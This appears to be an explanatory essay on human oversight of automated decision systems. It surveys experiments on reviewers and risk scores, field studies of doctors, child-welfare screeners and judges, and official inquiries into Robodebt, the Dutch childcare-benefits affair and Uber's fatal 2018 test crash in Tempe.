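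Reviewers who actively check the work can also miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their success in finding defects varied a lot between tasks, while their confidence hardly changed. A manager could not have told which approvals to doubt by asking these reviewers how sure they were or by counting the tests they ran.

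Some of the earliest results of this kind came from studies of risk scores in criminal justice. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 members of the public to predict whether defendants released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. A control group saw only a short profile of each defendant, while the others also saw a risk score. People who saw the score made worse predictions than the score itself. When the score suggested a higher risk than people would otherwise have estimated, it influenced them 25.9 percent more strongly if the defendant was Black.

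The best argument for having a reviewer is that they can find out something new, and this experiment did not test that. Participants saw only the five facts that the score already used, plus race and gender, and could not ask anyone for more, whereas Ana's caseworker could phone her employer. The experiment suggests only that people cannot improve on a score by thinking again about the same facts.

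### Changing what reviewers see and what they earn

According to the precondition argument, reviewers should do better when people earlier in the process give them better conditions. A second 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, reported in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tests this more directly than most. In it, 1,156 participants predicted defendants' behaviour and 732 predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. Each participant judged 40 cases under one of six arrangements.

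Participants gave a percentage risk, and each prediction earned a score of

$$1 - (\text{prediction} - \text{outcome})^2$$

where the outcome is 1 if the person reoffended, missed court or defaulted, and 0 otherwise. Someone who says 50 percent scores 0.75 either way. The researchers then asked how far each arrangement closed the gap between unaided people and the risk tool:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_t - S_B}{S_R - S_B}$$

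Here *S<sub>t</sub>* is the average score under the arrangement, *S<sub>B</sub>* the average for unaided people and *S<sub>R</sub>* the tool's own average. A gain of 0 means people did no better than they did unaided, and a gain of 1 means they did as well as the tool. For defendants, unaided people averaged 0.750 and the tool 0.803. People who made their own prediction before seeing the tool's averaged 0.782, a gain of about 0.6.

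| Arrangement | Gain, defendants | Gain, loans |
|---|---|---|
| See the tool's prediction | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Predict first, then see the tool's prediction and revise | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| See the tool's prediction, then learn how each case turned out | 0.01 | 0.33 |

Predicting first also made people treat Black and white defendants more equally. When the tool gave a higher risk than unaided people did, participants who saw its prediction without first making their own moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants, but only about an eighth of the way for white defendants. Predicting first reduced that difference by 81.5 percent. Part of the improvement in accuracy came from practice, because people who had seen the tool's answers on earlier cases made better first guesses on later ones.

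People were less accurate when they learned the outcomes than when they saw only the tool's prediction. Each outcome was either bad or not, and after the first result many participants started predicting 0 or 100 percent. The professionals in the European study had complained about a lack of feedback, so an organisation might well send its reviewers the result of every case, thinking this would help them. A monthly table of error rates might work better, but Green and Chen did not test one.

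Explanations of the tool's prediction did not improve accuracy either. Evidence from other studies is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no significant effect. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but they warn that this comparison is exploratory and cannot show that the explanations caused the difference. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

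Two experiments tested the effect of bonuses. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was likely to add most improved the joint performance of people and AI, and fixed bonuses did not have the same effect. The targeted bonuses also made the work more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks. An employer could use such a scheme only if it could predict which cases need a person, and would have to accept slower work. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for correct ratings did not raise overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance. But among people working without assistance, those offered the bonus did better on the items the model got wrong.

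Withholding the machine's answer may be more promising. In the same 2025 study, the researchers found no sign that people relied too much on the model when they were given search results and evidence without its reasoning or verdict. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that people who answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the model's answer, did not show the same weakness on the items the model got wrong. AutoAnalysis associates dividing the work between people and AI with better results, though again without establishing a cause. Ana's agency might ask a caseworker whether two payroll entries describe the same wages, and show the score of 0.64 only after the caseworker has answered.

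These experiments support part of the precondition argument. Reviewers performed differently when somebody else changed the order of the screens, the bonus or the division of the work, but the gains were modest. People could not reliably judge the tool's accuracy or their own under any of Green and Chen's arrangements. An agency could therefore improve the conditions of review, and its reviewers could still miss many errors. None of these results came from giving people more time per case, the condition that staffing decisions control most directly.

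### Better predictions and worse decisions

A reviewer who predicts risk more accurately may still make worse decisions. A judge has to weigh the chance that a defendant will miss court against the harm of jailing someone who has not been convicted, and a risk score estimates only the first. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether showing people a score changes how they weigh the two.

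The researchers recruited 2,140 members of the public, who decided whether to detain defendants or whether to approve government loans for home improvements. Because seeing a score also changes people's estimates of risk, simply comparing decisions made with and without one could not have answered the question. The researchers therefore compared how often participants detained defendants, or rejected applicants, whom they believed to be equally risky.

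The score changed how participants weighed risk. In the detention task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loans task, they became more cautious at every level of risk and gave out 8.3 percent less aid. Their predictions became more accurate in both tasks, so an agency that measured only accuracy would have considered the score a success.

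These effects were modest, and the participants were not officials. If the same effects occur in practice, whoever adds a risk score to the caseworker's screen also makes the agency's policy stricter, perhaps without meaning to, and the caseworker is unlikely to notice. This is the strongest experimental support for the upstream account, because the change occurred even though participants kept full control of every decision.

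### When the software leaves one option

Some systems remove the options that the software classifies as unsafe. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched ten short videos of a delivery drone in trouble. They had seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen listed six actions, and the software left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. The correct action was available in every round except the last, when every action led to a crash.

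People with a single option chose the correct action more often than those with more, and felt less responsible for the crash. Neither result differed significantly among people with two, four or six options. Participants could refuse every action offered, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

Accuracy improved only when the software had in effect made the choice, which was also when people felt least responsible. This is a problem for anyone who wants a reviewer both to make a system safer and to answer for it. An organisation that mainly wants fewer crashes might do better to let the software act and hold someone else accountable. One that wants the reviewer to answer for the outcome has to give the reviewer a real choice, which in this experiment meant accepting more crashes.

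The people with one option felt less responsible themselves, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible than the others did. However, the participants were not experienced drone supervisors, and the researchers did not ask about the company operating the drone, which would have decided how much choice they had.

### What a laboratory can settle

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. The criticism is fair, but it is hard to tell whether the artificial setting makes reviewers look better or worse than they would be in practice. Volunteers have less to lose than officials and may take less care. They also know they are being watched and have no backlog, which should help them. In AutoAnalysis, people recruited through online task platforms gained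 less from AI than other participants did, so Green and Chen's volunteers may not be a good guide to professionals.

Green and Chen defend the use of volunteers on the grounds that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as everyone else, and that earlier experiments with the public found behaviour close to what researchers later saw among judges. They add that an experiment can reveal some problems before anyone adopts a system, while evidence from working agencies arrives only after the system has affected many people. The article in The Parliament Magazine goes further and proposes requiring randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems. If reviewers could not prevent a system's biases, the proposal would bar its use in its current form. Such a trial would provide the evidence needed for Green's proposed release approval, provided that the volunteers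 had the same screens, caseload and powers as the real reviewers.

A trial can show how well people review under those conditions, but not who should be held accountable when they fail. Two readers could accept every figure in Anthropic's study and still disagree about whether the testers were to blame. One could say that nobody can read the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first, so the blame belongs to whoever designed the prompts. The other could reply that the command was clearly dangerous and that 143 people stopped it. A larger sample would not resolve this, because they disagree about how much care one can fairly demand of a person.

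Experiments can, however, change what an organisation ought to know. Hilbert holds people responsible for foreseeable kinds of harm. Before anyone had measured how reviewers perform after 50 prompts, a manager could honestly have believed that having a person approve each action was a reliable safeguard. A manager who has read the study and still relies on that safeguard will find it harder to blame the reviewer.

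## Records from organisations that use automated decisions

That manager could also learn from organisations where people already review automated decisions routinely. Nobody arranged their work as an experiment, so researchers rely on circumstances that happen to allow a fair comparison, such as a software fault or a rota that assigns cases to judges almost at random. Most of the detailed studies cover 2013 to 2020, when systems typically gave a person a score or a recommendation, whereas some newer systems leave the worker nothing to decide.

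### Predicting cost instead of illness

Ji's example of a system that measures need by predicted cost is an algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for a programme of extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital, the data behind the scores, and data on the patients' later health. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

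The developer had trained the algorithm to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But cost depends on how much care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor access to transport, competing demands from work and lower trust in the health system.

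Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one can't get time off work to see a specialist. Her bills are lower, and the algorithm correctly predicts that they will stay lower, so it gives her a lower score. This is how Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to reach the same score, although the algorithm did not use race. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

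The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, to see how much that choice mattered. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The model that predicted flare-ups was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the cost model's group.

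A better-known figure from the same paper, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent in the Black share of patients above the cutoff, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The rise measures the size of the gap, and none of the new models came close to closing it.

Doctors had the authority to correct some of this by enrolling patients whose scores were too low for automatic selection. The researchers compared actual enrolment with other ways of filling the same number of places.

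| Who gets the places | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Patients actually enrolled | 19.2% |
| Patients drawn at random from those with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health | 29.2% |

The doctors' choices produced almost the same result as a random draw, and the small difference could be due to chance. The third row shows that they could have done better. A doctor could notice that one patient was sicker than the score suggested, but could not see from a single file that this happened more often with Black patients, because the gap averaged only about one condition and patients with the same score presumably differ by more than that. Patients below the 55th percentile were not referred to a doctor at all.

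A hospital director approving the system could easily have missed the problem too. If the director had asked for accuracy by race, the cost figures would have looked reassuring. Finding the problem required asking whether cost was the right thing to predict, and the developer had ordinary reasons for choosing it. The programme was partly meant to save money, and insurance records measure cost well. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost to judge the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms. This is strong evidence that people earlier in the process can determine much of a decision before a reviewer sees the case.

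The case also shows that retraining can reduce an algorithm's bias. HealthExec reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84 percent by retraining the algorithm on a combination of health and cost. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) still counts the case as an example of an "accountability vacuum", where responsibility for designing, buying, monitoring and correcting a clinical system isn't clearly allocated or doesn't work in practice.

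### Screeners who corrected a faulty score

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using administrative records about the people involved. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation. A screener could close such a report only with a supervisor's approval.

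The county later discovered that live database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so a family's score could leave out part of its history. Most of the resulting errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017.

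The screeners used the tool but didn't follow it blindly. Of the reports that would have deserved the mandatory label, they sent 58 percent for investigation before the tool arrived and 71 percent afterwards. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers then accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the screeners seem to have had good reasons for their choices.

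Screeners were less good at resisting false alarms. When a report was labelled mandatory, they sent it for investigation 66 percent of the time overall, and 57 percent of the time when the label was a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that screeners corrected overestimates below the highest scores. Ana's flag was an overestimate, so these results are less encouraging for her than for a child whose history had disappeared.

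Screeners could make the corrections because they had heard the call and had both access to the original records and time to read them. Those records were correct even when the tool's copy contained zeros. The screeners had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. The tool displayed no explanation. The researchers think a list of its inputs might have helped screeners spot the fault, but might also have led them to think they needn't open the original records.

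These are close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight, and people other than the screeners had put nearly all of them in place. The county had kept the old records system open to screeners and let them disagree with the score. Because the conditions were all present at once, the study cannot show which mattered most. It also gives no sign that the screeners recognised the fault itself. They compensated for it case by case while the tool kept producing wrong scores.

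The recalculated scores may make the screeners' decisions look better than they were. Some differed from the displayed scores because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call. If an investigation identified a new suspect, the recalculated score could be higher partly because the screener had ordered the investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes probably affected scores less than the zeros did.

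### Judges who overrode a working tool

American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, often after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 such decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

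A judge might override the tool because she wants to release more people, without disagreeing about who is risky. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here *M<sub>j</sub>* is the share of defendants released by judge *j* who then missed court or were arrested again. *M<sub>s(j)</sub>* is the share who would have done so if the tool had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A positive difference means the judge did worse than the tool.

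*M<sub>s(j)</sub>* is hard to measure because it includes people whom the tool would have released but the judge jailed. Someone in jail can't miss court, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Assuming the best and then the worst about all of them puts the share of judges who do worse than the tool anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, a range too wide to be useful.

Angelova and colleagues used the court's rota to narrow this down. Defendants arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges more or less at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. If one judge released everybody below a certain score, the misconduct rate among those people would be the true rate for the whole group. Where no judge did, they plotted all 62 judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 percent release. For all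 defendants together, the line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent. Repeating this for a series of score cutoffs gave them the tool's expected result at each judge's release rate.

On this measure, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool. The researchers estimate that 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. The method assumes that the line continues in roughly the same direction beyond the available data. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption about the remaining defendants that most favoured the judges, at least 87 percent still did worse than the tool.

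The other 10 percent of judges improved on the tool and generally reduced racial disparities too. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience and political affiliations, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, and afterwards detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

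The judges gave defendants far less of a hearing than the Supreme Court required for welfare recipients. They usually decided from a written report before the defendant appeared by video, and the appearance generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the tool ignored, such as a detailed description of the charges, and the best judges evidently found something useful in it. Nobody knows how many of the others would have improved on the tool if they had listened to the defendant before deciding.

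The screeners look much better than the judges, but the two studies addressed different questions. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether people noticed when a score was wrong, while Angelova and colleagues examined whether people improved on a tool that was working as intended. The same person could correct a faulty score and still, on average, make a sound one worse. An organisation that cannot tell when its tool is broken has a reason to keep such people, even though they make decisions worse when the tool is working.

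These results are also hard to use for holding anyone accountable. The researchers could estimate how many judges did worse than the tool, but most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to grade them reliably. The threat of removal by voters changed judges' decisions without making them more accurate. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed more recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

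### Changing the recommendation but not the facts

A recommendation can influence an official even if it adds no information about the case. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025) that the underlying risk predictions had not changed. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced the consequences judges would face for a mistake. Whoever decides which scores lead to which recommendation therefore affects how much risk judges are willing to take.

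American immigration officers used a tool that recommended whether to detain people, and in June 2017 it stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that the tool then recommended detention much more often, but officers became only slightly more likely to override those recommendations. Supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone.

The officers kept their formal power to disagree, but a change made elsewhere still affected most of their decisions. This fits the upstream account, though automation bias may not explain it. Officers could have understood the change as an instruction from the agency, and a supervisor who reversed their releases would have confirmed that impression. If so, they were obeying a policy, and the people who changed the tool should answer for it.

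### An accurate model in a badly lit room

In Thailand, nurses photograph the eyes of people with diabetes to look for damage that can lead to blindness. A nurse used to assess each photograph before sending it to a specialist, and nurses varied in how well they could do this. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics that were trying a Google model to assess the photographs.

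*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial within Thailand's national screening programme in which the model assessed 7,651 patients and detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7 percent accuracy. But the model could only assess photographs of sufficient quality, and it rejected between 8 and 39 percent of images in Thailand, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* describes poor lighting, failed internet connections and patients who had to make another appointment.

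A nurse can retake a photograph, but cannot install blinds or a faster connection, or lower the image quality the model requires. The developer set that requirement cautiously because the model might miss disease in a dark image. As a result, some patients had to travel again.

Staffing probably also matters. An American study reported by MDedge found that 42.5 percent of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5 percent from specialist clinics. Medical assistants took the photographs in primary care and trained photographers took those in the specialist clinics, though the two settings may also have had different patients. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 comment in The Lancet Digital Health, said that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

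The Thai trial kept one check at decision time, with specialists reading every image after the model. They could correct a wrong diagnosis but could do little about an image too dark to read. The health ministry would have learned almost nothing about that problem from a report of the model's accuracy alone. A limited trial in ordinary clinics is therefore a sensible condition of release.

### Workers who answer for decisions they did not make

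The nurses, judges and screeners all had some say in the outcome. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, including five who worked in banks where software approved or refused loans. These bankers had to tell customers the result, and one said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it."

Staff often had little information to help them explain the system's decisions. A loan officer described two friends in very similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan, and he could give neither of them a reason. Two branch managers recalled customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the system had misjudged these customers, but they had little opportunity to add the missing context or change the result.

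Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". On Bovens's stricter definition, the bankers are not quite accountable and are closer to spokespeople, because customers can question them but have no formal power to impose consequences, and the conduct isn't the bankers' own. The person who set the lending rules never meets the customer, and the customer's complaint may stop with someone who cannot act on it.

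Other workers could still disagree with the software but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that his team normally followed the software's recommendation and expected anyone who disagreed to explain why. A supply chain analyst complained that colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everybody else's work. His complaint is reasonable, because a schedule only works if most people follow it. The doctors in the study were in a better position, because their profession expected them to question the software's suggestions.

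The sixteen interviews show that "human oversight" can describe quite different jobs. An organisation chart would not necessarily distinguish the doctor who decides from the banker who only communicates a decision. The interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are.

### Missing cases and missing comparisons

Override rates are the easiest of these records to collect, but they show little about the quality of review. The judges rejected 18 percent of recommendations and mostly got worse results by doing so, while the screeners declined to investigate 34 percent of the reports labelled mandatory and did so more often when the label was wrong.

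Judging an override requires knowing what happened afterwards, but the decision often makes that impossible to learn. If a defendant is jailed, no one finds out whether they would have missed court. If a screener closes a report, no social worker visits to find out whether the child was in danger. At Ana's agency, caseworkers check 900 flagged claims a month, so the agency learns something about those and almost nothing about the other 9,100. If it later retrains the software on its investigations, its earlier decisions will have determined which claims are in the training data.

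Researchers also need to know what would have happened otherwise. The judges' rota and the fault in Allegheny County happened to make this possible to study. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare targets because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and separate measures of health. They point out that companies usually keep large systems like this one closed to outsiders, and De-Arteaga and colleagues praise Allegheny County for being willing to disclose errors, a willingness they consider uncommon. Published studies therefore come disproportionately from organisations that give researchers access. These organisations may be better run than the rest, so their reviewers may have worked in unusually good conditions.

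An agency could create its own comparisons with less effort than a full experiment would take. It could record the score each caseworker saw, assign files to caseworkers at random, and hide the score in a small share of cases. It could also check 100 unflagged claims a month, chosen at random. At 20 minutes each, these checks would take about 33 of the caseworkers' 300 hours and leave just under 18 minutes for each flag. The agency would be investigating some people only for comparison, so it should keep paying them during the investigation.

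## What inquiries into failures found

Few organisations make such comparisons, and the public often learns how an automated system worked only after an official inquiry into its failure. Investigators can demand documents and testimony that researchers rarely get. Three well-documented inquiries examined welfare debts in Australia, childcare benefits in the Netherlands, and a death caused by a test vehicle in Arizona.

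### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each.

Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes how the software compared tax office records of earnings with the income people had reported every fortnight while on benefits. The tax figures usually covered a whole year, so the software divided them evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

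Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefits. She then loses the job, correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights, and receives a benefit of A$500 in each. Averaging spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates that she was entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. It bills her for 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The method works for someone whose pay never changes, but people who move on and off benefits often have irregular work.

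The software did this arithmetic correctly. The harm came from the decision to treat an average as proof of a debt and to make recipients disprove the debt. Officials had previously checked such discrepancies with employers, but now recipients had to find payslips from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year.

The best opportunity to stop the robodebt scheme came before it was built. The Department of Human Services proposed it, and officials at the Department of Social Services warned in January and February 2015 that it might need a change in the law. On 20 February the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned this possibility and agreed to develop the proposal. But the version that went to cabinet did not disclose the plan to use income averaging, and the Royal Commission found it misleading, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal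 commission findings*. Hill's theory that doubts disappear on the way up an organisation assumes that everyone involved is competent and honest, but here the minister had the doubt in writing and it did not reach the cabinet.

Later, many people did get a hearing from someone who could overrule the software. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases, and several oversight agencies looked into the scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that it still continued until 2019. The tribunal's members had usable authority only over the debts that came before them. The department could have appealed and sought a ruling with wider effect, but it accepted its losses and kept sending debt notices.

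Caseworkers with time to contact employers before notices went out would have prevented many of the false debts. At two hours a case, checking 400,000 people would have taken 800,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for nearly 500 people. Their wages would have been affordable compared with A$1.73 billion, but the scheme was meant to save money partly by avoiding such work.

An upstream rule would have been much cheaper, and one already existed. The averaging method did not comply with the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act, according to APRA's summary of the inquiry's findings, *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024). The scheme lacked an approver who refused to continue without seeing legal advice about the method.

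The government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts that relied on averaging. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised for the scheme that June. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022 and examined how officials and ministers had created and defended the scheme. Her report called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Albanese, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Holmes found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled, and he rejected this finding. She also criticised senior officials and the offices of the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner, two of the bodies that should have been overseeing the scheme (*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, on the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2023).

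Findings against individuals took longer. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct. It could not punish those who had already left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people Holmes referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025.

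So a forum can work through the problem of many hands, but doing so takes far more effort than a person contesting a A$4,000 debt could manage. Holmes's commission heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an advance towards childcare costs and later works out how much each family was entitled to. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to check more closely. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

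The model affected who came under suspicion, but the worst financial harm came afterwards, when officials often demanded the entire year's benefit back from parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs.

Under a proportional rule, a family with childcare costs of €13,500, a benefit of €12,000 and receipts for only €13,200 would keep 13,200/13,500 of the benefit, and so would keep about €11,733 and repay about €267. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the family would have to repay the full €12,000, about 45 times as much. A fairer model would have spread these demands more evenly across the population without making any of them smaller.

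Several groups could have changed the rule. Parliament had passed the underlying law, officials chose a strict reading of it, and ministers could have told them to stop. In 2017 a lawyer at the benefits office advised in writing that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

Judges could also have stopped the demands for full repayment. Parents could take their case to an independent court, which had the file and enough time to read it, but many still lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, held for years that the law required full repayment. In October 2019 it ruled instead that officials could reduce the repayment to an amount proportionate to the error.

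This case is difficult for both sides of the argument about usable authority. The judges had more information and independence than almost any reviewer of an automated decision, which counts against the idea that a good hearing is enough. But the legislation constrained them less than they thought, since they later reached a different answer under the same law. If they had read it that way earlier, review would have prevented much of the harm, and far more than one family would have benefited, because lower courts and officials follow the Council of State. An upstream rule limiting repayment to the amount in dispute would have had the same effect from the start, without any parent having to go to court.

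The Dutch parliament held two inquiries. The first, in December 2020, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It also criticised the judges and parliament itself, which had passed the law. In response, the cabinet spoke of a "black page" in the history of Dutch government, according to a later government letter about the second inquiry.

The second committee examined decades of policy on fraud and reported in February 2024. The Speaker of the lower house said on accepting the report that checks and balances had not worked, that officials had missed clear signals, and that people who fought the system had almost no chance of winning (Tweede Kamer, *Toespraak Voorzitter*, 2024).

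The whole Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. This was an unusually severe consequence, but it was partly symbolic, because an election was due two months later and Mark Rutte returned as prime minister after it. The state offered affected parents at least €30,000 each, but working out who had lost what has taken years.

Political follow-up was also slow. The outgoing cabinet left the substantive reply to the 2024 report to its successor. The new cabinet sent it on 5 December, more than nine months after the report was published, according to the Dutch government's *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening* (2024). In October, the opposition politician Stultiens had asked what was taking so long, given the committee's warning that another such scandal could happen tomorrow (*Vragen van het lid Stultiens (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister-President*, 2024).

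### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

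| Seconds before impact | The driving system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
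| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator takes the wheel | Steers left |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Even after the pause, the system would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that could prevent the collision, not if it would only make the impact less severe.

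All this left the operator to handle the emergency, and she got no alert when the pause began. The board calculated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. The operator was looking towards her phone, which was streaming a television programme. So a reviewer with usable authority could have prevented this death. The operator had working brakes, a clear view, training and permission to take over, which is most of what that authority requires.

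But Uber had made it hard to stay attentive. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures and get worse as the system gets more reliable. Uber had put two people in each car until about five months before the crash, when it switched to one, partly so it could run more cars. That person had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. Even so, their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, so Uber had good reason to know that the problem was not confined to one person.

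Uber also removed a protection that did not depend on anyone's attention. It disabled the Volvo's standard automatic emergency braking during tests because the system's radar might interfere with Uber's own. Volvo's simulations suggest that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a reconstruction by the British organisation Thatcham Research, an ordinary Volvo of the same model either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In Uber's own simulation, which used software from September 2018, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This result deserves less weight because Uber had revised the software after learning what went wrong.

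A rule against disabling the factory brakes without an equally good replacement would therefore have given the pedestrian a better chance, even with a distracted operator. Officials could have imposed such a rule but had not. Arizona's governor regulated testing by executive order and had Uber's tests suspended eight days after the crash, but the state did not require companies to apply before testing a car with someone inside. The federal agency responsible for vehicle safety standards had set none for automated driving systems and asked developers only for voluntary safety reports.

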